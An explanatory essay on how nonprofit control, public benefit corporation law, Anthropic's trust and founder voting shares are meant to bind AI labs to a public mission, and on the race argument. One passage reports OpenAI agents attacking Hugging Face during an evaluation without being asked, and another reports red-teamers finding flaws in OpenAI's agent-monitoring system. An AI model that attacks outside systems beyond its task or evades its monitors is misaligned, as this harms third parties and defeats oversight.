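# Whether wealthy founders and nonprofit structures can steer AI development toward public benefit

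## The legal forms, the companies and the people

Several of the laboratories that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) started with money from rich individuals who said they wanted the technology to benefit everyone. These founders and donors set up charities, trusts and special classes of shares, hoping that these structures would keep the laboratories to that aim under pressure from investors and competitors. People disagree about whether such arrangements can steer AI development toward public benefit, even when they agree about how dangerous the technology might become.

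By late 2026 the dispute concerns two very large organisations. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, answers to a nonprofit called the OpenAI Foundation. At the end of 2025 the Foundation held about $167 billion, nearly all of it in OpenAI shares and rights to more. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) quotes a New York Times report that ranks it as the largest US charity by estimated assets. Anthropic, a close rival that makes the Claude models, began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. Yet a trust whose members have no financial stake in the company has the right to fill four of its seven board seats, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reported a message in which Dario Amodei,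 the chief executive, promised after the debut that the company "will not bend to either business or political pressure". Much of the dispute is about what, besides his word, would hold the company to that promise.

Both companies work on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time and the work of building them. Supporters of the unusual structures usually appeal to existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Assessing these structures also depends largely on counterfactual effect, the difference between what happened and what would have happened without a given person or organisation. If a donor pays for a laboratory that somebody else would have built eighteen months later, the counterfactual effect is that the laboratory exists eighteen months sooner, plus whatever the donor changed about how it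 works. Either effect could be for the worse.

### What each legal form demands of a director

Directors and trustees control assets that belong to other people or to a cause, so the law gives them a fiduciary duty to act for those they serve rather than for themselves. They must keep their private interests out of their decisions and inform themselves properly first. Whom or what they serve depends on the legal form.

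Suppose a laboratory has finished training a new model. Internal tests produced ambiguous evidence that the model could help an amateur attack a power grid. A six-month delay to find out would cost $3 billion in sales and probably give a competitor the lead. One director wants to vote for the delay.

In an ordinary corporation, the director serves the stockholders. Akin Gump's *Delaware Public Benefit Corporations* (2013) says that directors have traditionally had a duty to maximise stockholder value in their decisions. Lawyers still argue about how strict that duty is, and in practice she has some room, because courts rarely second-guess directors who are well informed and have no personal stake. She can vote for the delay if she believes that an attack on the grid would ruin the company, or bring lawsuits and regulation that cost more than the lost sales. She cannot safely concede that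 the delay is bad for stockholders even in the long run and still vote for it for the sake of strangers. When Anthropic announced its trust in 2023, it pointed out that only stockholders can elect, remove or sue directors, and that companies often pay directors in shares, which ties their own wealth to the share price.

A nonprofit corporation has no stockholders. Its founders write a charitable purpose into its charter, and the director serves that purpose. The organisation may earn a surplus, pay competitive salaries and even own a profitable company, but it cannot distribute the surplus to the people who control it. Lawyers call this ban the non-distribution constraint. If the purpose is that AI should benefit humanity, the lost $3 billion counts against the delay only to the extent that the money would have served humanity, and the director doesn't have to justify the delay by long-run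 returns. Investors can't vote her out either, since nonprofit boards commonly choose their own successors.

The weak point of the nonprofit form is enforcement. A charity exists to benefit the public, but members of the public generally cannot sue it for straying from its purpose. That job falls mainly to the state attorney general. OpenAI restructured its business in October 2025 after nearly a year of talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, according to its board chair, Taylor (2025), in *Built to benefit everyone*. If the director in the example voted instead to release the model at once, and so betrayed the charity's purpose, very few people could sue her.

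Delaware, where most large US companies incorporate, created an intermediate form in August 2013, the public benefit corporation (PBC). A PBC is a for-profit company that has stockholders and may pay dividends. The Delaware Code's *Duties of directors* (2026) requires its directors to balance three interests: the stockholders' money, the welfare of other people whom the company materially affects, and the particular public benefit that its charter names. Anthropic's charter says that the company will develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly, so that humanity gains from it in the long run. Unlike a director of an ordinary corporation, a PBC director can say openly that a delay will cost the stockholders money and that she supports it because people outside the company might otherwise get hurt.

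She could also lawfully vote for release. The statute sets no weights for the three interests. A balancing decision satisfies Delaware law if the director was informed and disinterested and some people of sound judgment would approve it. Under the same section of the Delaware Code, a director owes no duty to outsiders merely because they have an interest in the public benefit, so the people near the power grid have no claim against her under the balancing rule. The stockholders still elect her, and only they may sue.

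Even stockholders can sue over the balancing duty only if they own enough shares. Under the Delaware Code's *Suits to enforce the requirements of § 365(a) of this title*, the plaintiffs must together own at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, the lesser of 2% and $2 million worth. At the price of its share offering, Anthropic's outstanding shares were worth about $1.1 trillion, so 2% would have been worth about $22 billion, while $2 million bought about 24,000 shares. Going public therefore gave many more investors standing to bring such a case. Some of them may care about the mission, while others may think the board cares about it too much.

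The balancing rule is worded as a requirement, but in 2023 Anthropic described the PBC form as giving its board "legal latitude", and conceded that it does not make directors directly accountable to anyone except stockholders. Anthropic's description is probably fairer than the rule's wording. The law is stricter about mergers. The Delaware Code forbids a nonprofit corporation without stock from merging with a PBC, so a charity cannot be absorbed into one that way.

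Anthropic responded to the gap in accountability with a purpose trust. In a normal trust, trustees manage property for particular people, who can take the trustees to court. A purpose trust serves a goal instead. Under the Delaware Code's *Trust for other noncharitable purposes* (2020), such a trust is valid without an identifiable beneficiary, and a person appointed by the trust's terms may enforce it. According to a summary by Plural Policy, a site that tracks state legislation, a later bill calls this person the "enforcer" and makes anyone who takes the role answerable to Delaware's courts. Anthropic says it organised its Long-Term Benefit Trust under Delaware common law and gave it the same purpose as the company. The company's board chose the first trustees, and the trustees elect their successors.

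A trustee does not vote on the six-month delay. She can help elect directors who take such risks seriously and help remove them if they do not. Her own duty is to the trust's purpose. Whether anybody could sue her for neglecting it depends largely on the trust agreement. That agreement was not public in October 2026, when *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong, described the company.

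The trust's power over the board comes from a special voting share. Most corporations give each share one vote and an equal claim on profits, but a charter can create a share that earns nothing but elects directors or outvotes all the others. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes one such share for the trust, Class T, which elects a majority of the authorised directors, and another for the seven co-founders, Class F, which carries 50.1% of the vote on matters that go to stockholders generally. The OpenAI Foundation has comparable rights over OpenAI Group, the PBC that runs OpenAI's business. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation appoints all of the company's directors and can replace them at any time. However, Not For Private Gain's *November update*, from a coalition that campaigned against OpenAI's first restructuring plan, says that although only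 the Foundation can appoint those directors, others can also dismiss them.

Special shares change who can dismiss the director after she votes on the delay, which may matter more to her than the wording of her legal duty. That duty stays the same, and she must still balance the same interests when she votes. This kind of control does not inherently favour caution. A founder with a majority of the votes can ignore worried stockholders as easily as investors who want the model released by Friday.

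### The laboratories and their backers

Founders have combined these forms in quite different ways, and some have changed their minds along the way.

| Laboratory | Founded | Principal founders | First funders | Original legal form | Present legal form |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind | 2010 | Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg, Mustafa Suleyman | Peter Thiel's Founders Fund, Jaan Tallinn, Elon Musk | British private company | Part of Google since 2014 |
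| Allen Institute for AI | 2014 | Paul Allen | Paul Allen | Nonprofit | Nonprofit (as of 2025) |
| OpenAI | 2015 | Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and others | Elon Musk and other donors | Nonprofit | PBC under a nonprofit's control |
| Anthropic | 2021 | Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and five others | Jaan Tallinn and other private investors | Delaware PBC | Delaware PBC, listed on Nasdaq; a trust elects most of the board |
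| xAI | 2023 | Elon Musk | Elon Musk, then outside investors | Nevada PBC | Part of SpaceX since February 2026 |
| Safe Superintelligence | 2024 | Ilya Sutskever, Daniel Gross, Daniel Levy | Andreessen Horowitz, Sequoia Capital and other venture firms | Ordinary corporation | Ordinary corporation (as of 2025) |
| LawZero | 2025 | Yoshua Bengio | Jaan Tallinn, the Future of Life Institute and other donors | Nonprofit | Nonprofit (as of 2025) |

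OpenAI has moved furthest from its original legal form. It was purely a nonprofit in 2015, added a for-profit subsidiary in 2019, and turned that subsidiary into a PBC in 2025. When OpenAI announced the PBC plan in May 2025, it called the PBC the standard for-profit structure among its competitors and gave Anthropic and xAI as examples, but xAI had already given up PBC status in 2024. A company can generally give up the status if its stockholders vote to do so, so being a PBC is not a guarantee.

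The same few people appear in the histories of several laboratories. Musk put money into DeepMind and then became an early financial backer of OpenAI (WTOP News, *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants*, 2026). He later sued OpenAI, accusing it of betraying its mission, and also started xAI. Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped to build Skype, backed three of the seven laboratories. Sutskever left OpenAI and founded Safe Superintelligence. Anthropic's co-founders also came largely from OpenAI; Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* lists them as the two Amodeis, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, was one of the first five trustees of Anthropic's trust and has since joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation.

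This overlap makes the laboratories unusually good to compare in one respect, because people with similar stated aims, and sometimes the same people, tried different legal forms within a few years of each other. But it also makes counterfactual effects much harder to estimate. Nobody can say with confidence whether Anthropic would exist without OpenAI, or what it would look like.

### Four positions

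Opinion on the whole project falls roughly into four camps, two in favour and two against.

- Somebody will build advanced AI in any case, so it is better that founders who take its dangers seriously get there first.
- Good founders are not enough, but a company can bind itself to a public mission if the right legal structure gives independent people real power over it.
- Laboratories with idealistic founders and rich backers have increased the danger, by drawing money and talent into the field and setting off a race.
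- Private benefactors have no right to make decisions of this size for everyone else, however wise or generous they are.

People often hold the first two views together, as Anthropic's founders plainly do. The two objections are easier to separate, because someone could think that the laboratories have made the world safer on balance and still believe that a handful of donors and directors should not have been the ones to decide the matter.

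The camps disagree on several factual questions. Can charity fund frontier AI, or must every serious laboratory take investors' money and meet their expectations? Can a nonprofit board prevail when the company's staff and investors oppose it? Can anyone outside enforce the mission if the board neglects it? Is Anthropic's trust sturdier than OpenAI's Foundation? Do the people in charge have private stakes that distort their judgment? Unfavorable answers would most damage the case for legal structure, which depends on nearly all of them. The objection that private benefactors have no right to decide depends on them least, since even honest directors with full power over a laboratory would still be people the public never chose.

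## The case for well-meaning founders building advanced AI first

The case for founding a laboratory to build a technology you consider dangerous needs four premises:

- Somebody will build advanced AI soon, whatever any single group decides.
- The outcome depends on the intentions and care of whoever builds it.
- A group with good intentions and enough money can reach the frontier.
- Its arrival adds little to the race.

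If all of these claims hold, such a group should build advanced AI. Founders seldom state the argument this plainly, but most of it appears in what they have written since 2015. They have said the least about the race.

### The founding emails, the launch and the Charter

On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up incubator Y Combinator, emailed Elon Musk about AI. Altman thought humanity could "almost definitely not" be stopped from developing it, so he wrote that it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. He proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI", in which some sort of nonprofit would hold the technology for the world and the researchers would earn start-up-style pay if the project worked. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* includes the exchange.

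A month later Altman suggested that a foundation own the technology and use it for the good of the world. Where it wasn't obvious what that meant, five people would decide: Altman, Musk, Bill Gates, the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Musk answered, "Agree on all". In November Altman added that the bylaws would require the board's consent before anyone released technology that might compromise humanity's safety. Neither man asks in the archive's emails from 2015 whether a new laboratory might lead Google to speed up its own work.

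OpenAI's founders thought hard about looking like serious competitors. Musk worried that $100 million would sound hopeless beside what Google and Facebook were spending, so he wanted to announce $1 billion and promised to cover any shortfall. In its launch statement on 11 December, OpenAI (2015) said that funders had committed $1 billion, though it expected to spend only a tiny fraction of this in the next few years. It argued that when human-level AI came within reach, the world would need a leading research institution able to put "a good outcome for all over its own self-interest".

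The statement also said that AI should be "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely". MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) and Conn's *OpenAI Announced* (2015) both quoted that wording. The copy on OpenAI's website now says only "as possible".

Within weeks, someone whose name is redacted in the archive wrote to Musk that giving AI away might increase the danger. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research director, agreed. He argued that if capabilities jumped suddenly, and a safe AI was harder to build than an unsafe one, publishing everything would help an unscrupulous person with a lot of hardware. He said OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building advanced AI, and that the word "open" meant everyone would share the benefits, not necessarily the science. Musk replied, "Yup." So the founders privately expected to decide when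 openness should end, and the public would have to trust their judgment about that too.

The OpenAI Charter of 2018 defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. It warned that the last stage of building AGI could become a race without time for safety precautions. It committed OpenAI to stop competing with and start assisting any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years. The Charter also said that OpenAI had to be at the cutting edge of capabilities, because advocacy alone would not be enough.

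The promise to stop and assist fits the argument unusually well. Someone who builds only because the alternative is worse should be willing to quit if the alternative turns out to be fine. But OpenAI would judge for itself whether a rival was aligned enough and close enough to AGI, and it left the details to case-by-case agreements. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* later cited the clause as part of a structure that aligned its incentives with a good outcome. Altman (2026) left the clause out of *Our principles*. He made a much weaker statement instead, that there would be periods when OpenAI needed to collaborate with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious problems before going further. Euronews (2026) read this as the end of the promise, although the Charter stayed on OpenAI's website.

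### Which premise carries the most weight

Governments' responses have largely supported the claim that somebody will build advanced AI anyway. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that stopping or pausing development is both infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first. According to Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Donald Trump rejected Amodei's earlier call to slow down, saying "whoever wins AI wins", while China's Global Times described it as an attempt to preserve American dominance.

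But the "somebody" who would build advanced AI anyway has changed since 2015, when it was Google. Alberto reckons that two American companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, now dominate the frontier and that the others will struggle to catch up. Both were started by people who thought that others would build advanced AI with less care. If he is right about their lead, advanced AI may well be coming regardless, but it's much less clear that it would be coming *this soon* without them. A verified US–Chinese agreement that both sides kept would be strong evidence against the premise that it is coming regardless, and so would a long stall at every laboratory outside the leading pair.

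Their position does settle whether such a group can reach the frontier. It can, though neither company got there on donations alone.

It is harder to say whether the builder's intentions matter. Amodei argues that the chance of disaster from building AI depends on which safeguards developers install, how carefully they train a model, how well they can look inside it, and whether they will hold it back when something looks wrong. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz replies that Amodei has to believe this, because Anthropic's strategy makes sense only if good operations and moderate caution can bring the risk down to an acceptable level. If controlling very capable AI is a scientific problem that nobody knows how to solve, a conscientious team may fail at it about as badly as a careless one.

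During an evaluation in July 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, though they had not been asked to. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, says that similar but less severe incidents have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. Founders' good intentions evidently don't prevent this. Good intentions may still make such failures rarer, but this is hard to test because the founders of most leading laboratories professed much the same aims.

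The premise about the race matters most, because the other three could all be true and the conclusion still false. Suppose, using invented numbers, that without the new group, others would build advanced AI with a 10% chance of catastrophe. The group would cut that to 5% if it got there first, and it has a one-in-three chance of doing so. If its entry doesn't change how the others behave, the overall risk falls to about 8.3% (a third of 5% plus two thirds of 10%).

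Suppose the extra competition makes the other developers hurry. If their risk rises to 12.5%, the overall risk returns to 10% and the benefit disappears. Above 12.5%, the well-meaning group has made the world more dangerous, however careful its own work is. If the others copy its safeguards instead and their risk drops to 8%, the overall risk falls to 7%. The result depends mostly on how the group affects its rivals, because in this example a rival will probably build advanced AI first. Formal models of AI races give one reason to worry about rushing, as each team has more to gain from skimping on safety when others are close behind.

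The early emails contain a little evidence on this. On the day of OpenAI's launch, Altman told Musk he had heard that DeepMind, by then part of Google, would make massive counteroffers to the whole founding team, and he asked to raise everyone's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. Two months later Musk told Greg Brockman, another founder, to go higher, or "we will get whipped by Deepmind". A bidding war for researchers doesn't prove that anybody trained a dangerous model sooner, but it makes it hard to believe that the new laboratory had no effect on its rivals' behaviour.

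Amodei writes that leading gives Anthropic more power to influence other companies for the better, but concedes that "being ahead also accelerates the field". He still thinks the company's record vindicates the strategy. thezvi objects that Anthropic pushes others to race toward superintelligence as well as to compete on safety, and that Amodei himself admits a laboratory can encourage competition on safety without leading. By that reasoning, even someone who accepts the theory needs a further reason for Anthropic to be in front.

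Internal documents could refute the premise. If they showed that Google or OpenAI brought a release forward or shortened its tests because a founder-led competitor was gaining, that would be strong evidence of harm. It would be evidence of benefit if rivals adopted expensive safeguards they would otherwise have skipped.

### How building is supposed to help

Founders say they help by doing safety research that needs frontier models, by setting practices that rivals copy, and by influencing the law.

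The research argument is that safety work benefits from access to the most capable models. OpenAI wrote in *Planning for AGI and beyond* that its best safety work had come from working with its most capable models. Anthropic's *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023) argued that some safety methods only work on large models, and that the most serious problems may not appear in small ones. Amodei uses the same reasoning to explain why he saw little sense in the 2023 calls for a pause but now wants to slow down. He argues that the models of that time could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so studying their dangers was like doing human psychology on bacteria. He calls current models an "almost endless gold mine" and thinks an extra year or two of study could greatly reduce the risk.

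This is a decent argument for having access to frontier models, but a weaker one for building them. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities and behaviour, reports that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents and found several new vulnerabilities. Neither organisation had to train a frontier model to do this. They did need OpenAI to give them access, and a founder can fairly answer that somebody has to run a laboratory willing to do so.

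Influence on law is the hardest of the three to credit to anyone. In January 2026, Amodei wanted legislation to start with transparency rules for every frontier company (SiliconANGLE, 2026). By November he was proposing much more, including mandatory risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. Lawmakers probably do listen more closely to someone who runs a leading laboratory, but they may also suspect that the company is asking for rules that suit it. The benefits of this route will remain mostly potential until a legislature enacts the more demanding measures.

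### Whether rivals copy safety practices

Amodei calls this copying the "race to the top". In Part 2, he says this means showing that a responsible practice is possible and then letting something like market pressure spread it, rather than building safe AI faster than others build unsafe AI. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a practice, he asks them to say so to the companies they turned down. He says those companies become much more interested after a few such conversations. That is plausible, but it is one chief executive's account of his own influence.

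Written safety frameworks are the oldest test of whether other companies follow a safety-minded developer's example. These documents commit a company to add safeguards as its models reach stated levels of capability, which is roughly how Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* describes Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic published that policy in September 2023. OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind with its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. All three appeared within eight months, which is quick for corporate policy. However, the British government had also asked the leading companies to publish safety policies before its AI summit in November 2023, so they might have written something similar without Anthropic's example. Companies can also loosen their frameworks, as Anthropic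 did in February 2026 when it dropped its own promise to pause.

The commitment to embedded evaluators is a cleaner case because the dates are so close together. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei proposed three steps. Frontier companies would give outside evaluators ongoing, "employee-like" access; companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress; and governments would seek wider coordination, including with authoritarian states. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes him as saying that evaluators could check at the level of "nuts and bolts" whether a company does what it claims. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*, reported on 12 September that Anthropic had committed only to the first step. Altman said the same day that employee-like access was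 a good idea and that OpenAI would adopt it too.

Carrying it out took longer. Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October, after about a month. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that both companies sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, and that Anthropic became more open as the talks went on. OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November, a little over two months after Altman's pledge. Apollo's terms are the easiest to compare with METR's at Anthropic. The OpenAI column draws on thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* and Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

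| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six employees, with office space and company hardware | Six people for four months |
| Access | Roughly that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams; no customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | Selected models, training data and monitoring records; OpenAI selects the staff they may speak to |
| Publication | Anthropic has no veto over findings; it can require narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public | OpenAI may request redactions, though not simply because a finding is unfavourable; Apollo needs OpenAI's confirmation, or independent proof, to publish what employees tell it |

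Anthropic gives its other evaluators less than it gives METR. The biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, for example, needs the company's approval to publish. But the METR arrangement comes close to what Amodei promised, and Anthropic had already tolerated some criticism. In May, METR (2026) had reviewed a section of one of Anthropic's risk reports and published its finding that the report did not adequately support its conclusion.

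OpenAI's programme falls short of Altman's pledge. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed free to talk to employees at all, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Mother Jones found a footnote in which OpenAI admitted that METR's work would be less expansive than METR had proposed. OpenAI answered that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations, that assessors may ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. thezvi is pleased that the programme exists but says it does not meet the pledge.

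OpenAI copied the promise within a day and adopted a weaker form of the practice within ten weeks. Anthropic's example probably helped, but OpenAI was also under other pressure. The Hugging Face attack had damaged its reputation. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* notes that California had just sued the company, and that OpenAI tied the programme to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that the leading companies signed in late September.

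Hosting embedded evaluators also demands less of a company than slowing its releases. After closely reading Anthropic's prospectus, thezvi concludes that the company will not pace frontier development on its own, because it thinks the remaining measures have to apply across the industry. Musk endorsed Amodei's call too, but added, according to Outlook India, that research itself was unlikely to slow. I think rivals do copy safety practices, and quickly, when they have to give up little to do so. That has some value, but it falls far short of the sacrifices that would be needed to offset a faster race.

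### Founder control, and which founder has it

The argument for the founders' 50.1% vote at Anthropic is that it lets them keep their positions after refusing profitable work. Amodei's promise at the November listing would be worth less without that vote. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* reported that the prospectus calls the seven co-founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission" and warns investors that decisions may go against their financial interests.

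Anthropic limited access to Mythos Preview, a model that was especially powerful for cybersecurity work. It also chose not to develop image and video generation so that it could put its computing power into research and safety. The limit on Mythos Preview is the better example of putting safety ahead of profit. Passing up image generation may have been right for safety, but a company might also do that simply because it expected to earn more from AI that writes code.

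The obvious reply is that this argument depends on who the founder is. The Straits Times points to Meta, which agreed in August to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns over children's safety, after years of pushing back against shareholders who tried to raise such issues at annual meetings. In that case outside investors asked for caution, and the company could ignore them because Mark Zuckerberg controls most of its votes.

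Anthropic spreads the power over seven people who must reach a majority. This guards against one person's whims but does less about a shared blind spot, since the seven left OpenAI together and have stayed united. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) is willing to take Amodei's writing seriously and concludes from it that people should stop entrusting him with so much power.

The founding of OpenAI shows how hard it is to pick the right person in advance. In April 2016 Musk wrote that the power of AI should be widely distributed and "not controlled by any one company or person", and gave this as the reason for creating OpenAI. By 2017 he was asking for full control, according to OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out*. ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil* reports that two of his co-founders told him he would hold too much power. A donor using the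 2015 emails to choose a trustworthy founder would have had little reason to reject him.

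## The case for binding a company to its mission by legal structure

Within ten years of OpenAI's founding, Musk had fallen out with it, Anthropic's seven founders had left to compete with it, and OpenAI had attached a large business to its charity. Advocates of binding legal structures expect such changes because founders get rich, lose interest or hand over to successors, and competition weakens the resolve of those who stay. They therefore want founders to bind themselves early, while they are still sincere, in a form that will hold when someone later wants to get out of it.

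Economists and lawyers developed a version of this argument decades before anyone applied it to AI, while trying to explain why nonprofits exist in fields where ordinary companies could do the same work.

### Why a ban on profit can make a promise believable

In 1980 the legal scholar Henry Hansmann proposed the theory of contract failure in *The Role of Nonprofit Enterprise*. A man who pays for his mother's place in a nursing home, for example, can't easily tell how the staff treat her when he isn't there. No court could measure it for him either, so nobody could write a contract that secures good care. The owner of a for-profit home could take his fees, hire fewer nurses and keep the difference. The non-distribution constraint substitutes for the missing contract by legally barring a nonprofit home's managers from keeping that difference for themselves, so they have less reason to cheat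 him and he has more reason to believe their promises.

*Purpose and Nonprofit Enterprise* (Hwang and Lund, 2025) calls contract failure the leading economic theory of nonprofit business but says it explains too little. Nonprofits and foundations also control firms that make beer, chocolate and furniture, and drinkers can judge the quality of beer for themselves. Hansmann himself wrote, in a reply to a critic, that contract failure is much weaker in the services commercial nonprofits typically sell than in those donors pay for. *Another Theory of Nonprofit Corporations* (Ellman, 1982) goes further, arguing that the theory is seriously flawed unless it is limited to donors.

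OpenAI began as the kind of organization the theory fits best. Its donors in 2015 had no practical way to check whether their money was making AI safer. Today it deals mostly with paying customers, who can judge whether ChatGPT has written a decent letter but not whether the company tested the model properly for dangers. Many of the people those dangers threaten aren't customers.

### The model, with numbers

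Glaeser and Shleifer (2001), in *Not-for-profit entrepreneurs*, turned Hansmann's idea into a mathematical model. An entrepreneur sells a product, collects the price, and only then chooses its quality, which no court can verify. In a for-profit firm, she keeps whatever she saves by lowering quality. In a nonprofit, she can spend it only on perks, such as a better office or longer holidays. She could have bought most of those with cash, so a dollar of perks is worth less to her than a dollar in cash. Under either form, shoddy work also troubles her conscience or damages her reputation.

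Suppose, with invented numbers, that cutting quality saves 100. An owner values the savings at 100, while a nonprofit manager values the resulting perks at 60. Both dislike shoddy work enough to offset a gain of 80. The owner therefore cuts quality and comes out 20 ahead. The manager is no more virtuous than the owner, but she maintains quality because cutting it would leave her 20 behind.

If the saving grows to 1,000, the manager's perks are worth 600 and her distaste is still worth 80, so she cuts quality too. In this example, the legal form changes the decision only when the saving is between 80 and about 133 (80 divided by 0.6). Below that range neither of them cuts quality, and above it both do.

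| Decision-maker, with a distaste worth 80 | Value of saving 100 | Value of saving 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Owner, who keeps all of it | 100: cuts quality | 1,000: cuts quality |
| Nonprofit manager, who values perks at 60% | 60: does not cut | 600: cuts quality |
| Outside director, who values perks at 5% | 5: does not cut | 50: does not cut |

The idea of an outside director also comes from Glaeser and Shleifer, who note that nonprofits often fill their boards with people who cannot enjoy the perks or do not want them, ideally donors. Anthropic's choice of trustees without a financial stake follows much the same logic. But an outside director's resistance to cutting quality still depends on how much she dislikes doing so. If she has no stake and no strong feelings, she has no reason to cut quality herself or to oppose others who want to.

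The jump to 1,000 also matters less to the manager than it seems to, because each additional perk is worth less to her than the last. Glaeser and Shleifer allow for this when they extend the model to donors. If she values 1,000 of perks at only 70, she still won't cut quality. But she would gain a great deal if she could turn the nonprofit into an ordinary company, because she could then use money that is now off limits to her.

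The same pressure affects a founder's original choice of legal form. Suppose buyers pay 400 for a product they trust and 200 for one they expect to be shoddy, and that it costs 200 to make well and 100 to make badly. Buyers expect an owner to make it badly, so she collects 200, spends 100 and is left with 20 after subtracting 80 for her distaste at selling a shoddy product. As a nonprofit manager she would collect 400, spend 200 and take the other 200 as perks worth 120 to her, so even a selfish founder would choose the nonprofit.

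If a boom then adds 400 to both prices, the owner gets 420 and the nonprofit manager only 360. The founder now prefers to own the company, as she would after any boom that added more than 250. Glaeser and Shleifer conclude that a very profitable firm is unlikely to be a nonprofit. They add that the nonprofit commitment has value only if the entrepreneur can't convert the firm and keep the profits. In 2001 they thought American law made the commitment fairly credible, despite some abuses. OpenAI's path from charity to public benefit corporation fits the model's prediction well, though its leaders said the reason was the need for capital.

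A nonprofit has less incentive to cheat than a company does, but also less incentive to keep costs down. *Agents Without Principals*, a law review article on how nonprofits and companies converge, warns that without shareholders a nonprofit can become inefficient or spend money on activities its patrons wouldn't choose to support. The waste might cost more than the profits shareholders would have taken. An AI laboratory that wasted computing power this way could fall behind the frontier and lose the influence over rivals that was supposed to justify its existence.

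*Rethinking the contract‐failure theory* (2026) finds that nonprofits are not generally more trustworthy than for-profits, and calls it a mistake to compare the two managers' gains from cheating with each other. The numbers above support the second point, since the manager holds back because 60 is less than 80, not because it is less than 100. An AI executive may have less to gain from cheating than an ordinary owner and still have a great deal to gain.

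### The argument for AI companies

In its 2023 announcement of the trust, Anthropic argued that the larger a company's externalities, the less likely ordinary corporate governance is to serve the public. Externalities are costs or benefits that fall on people outside a transaction. Customers, workers and suppliers can bargain with a company over how it affects them, but the general public can't. Anthropic thought AI's externalities might be larger than any before. It intended the trust for extreme cases and did not expect it to interfere in everyday business. For instance, the trust was meant to ensure that leaders had reason to check a future model for catastrophic risks when they might otherwise hurry to be first to market.

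Morley, Berger and Simmerman, outside lawyers who helped design and draft Anthropic's trust, set out the case for it in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*. They say the founders saw that AI might soon be immensely powerful, and that the laws and norms restraining other powerful technologies did not yet restrain the companies building it. The founders also believed that Anthropic could lead on safety only if it led in technology and sales. So the lawyers needed a structure that would commit the company to its mission and still let investors make money.

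The lawyers' solution borrows from the nonprofit sector by having trustees choose their own successors, much as the directors of a nonprofit hospital do. Trustees serve one-year terms so that their peers regularly reconsider them. A large enough majority of stockholders can change the trust without the trustees' consent, which the lawyers present as a failsafe. Morley and colleagues are writing about their own client, but they claim fairly little for the trust, calling it "a kind of modest experiment".

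The argument for binding a nursing home to its mission doesn't fully carry over to Anthropic. In Glaeser and Shleifer's model, buyers pay more for a product they trust, which makes up for what the commitment costs the seller. Hardly any customers pay a laboratory extra for not endangering strangers. Anthropic may win some recruits and some goodwill from lawmakers, but in the extreme cases it created its trust to handle, the commitment mostly reduces its profits, while its competitors may face no such loss. This makes legal structure more necessary, because the market won't hold the company to its mission, but also harder to keep.

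Defenders of nonprofit control of OpenAI asked for a stricter rule. In December 2024, OpenAI proposed to separate its charity from its business. A public benefit corporation (PBC) would run all the AI work, while the charity worked on health care, education and science. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) objects that a PBC structure would at best have required directors to balance the mission against shareholders' interests. Under the structure OpenAI had used since 2019, the mission came first and the commercial arm existed only to fund it. Control by a charity also kept the business subject to oversight by the attorneys general, who police charities but not PBCs.

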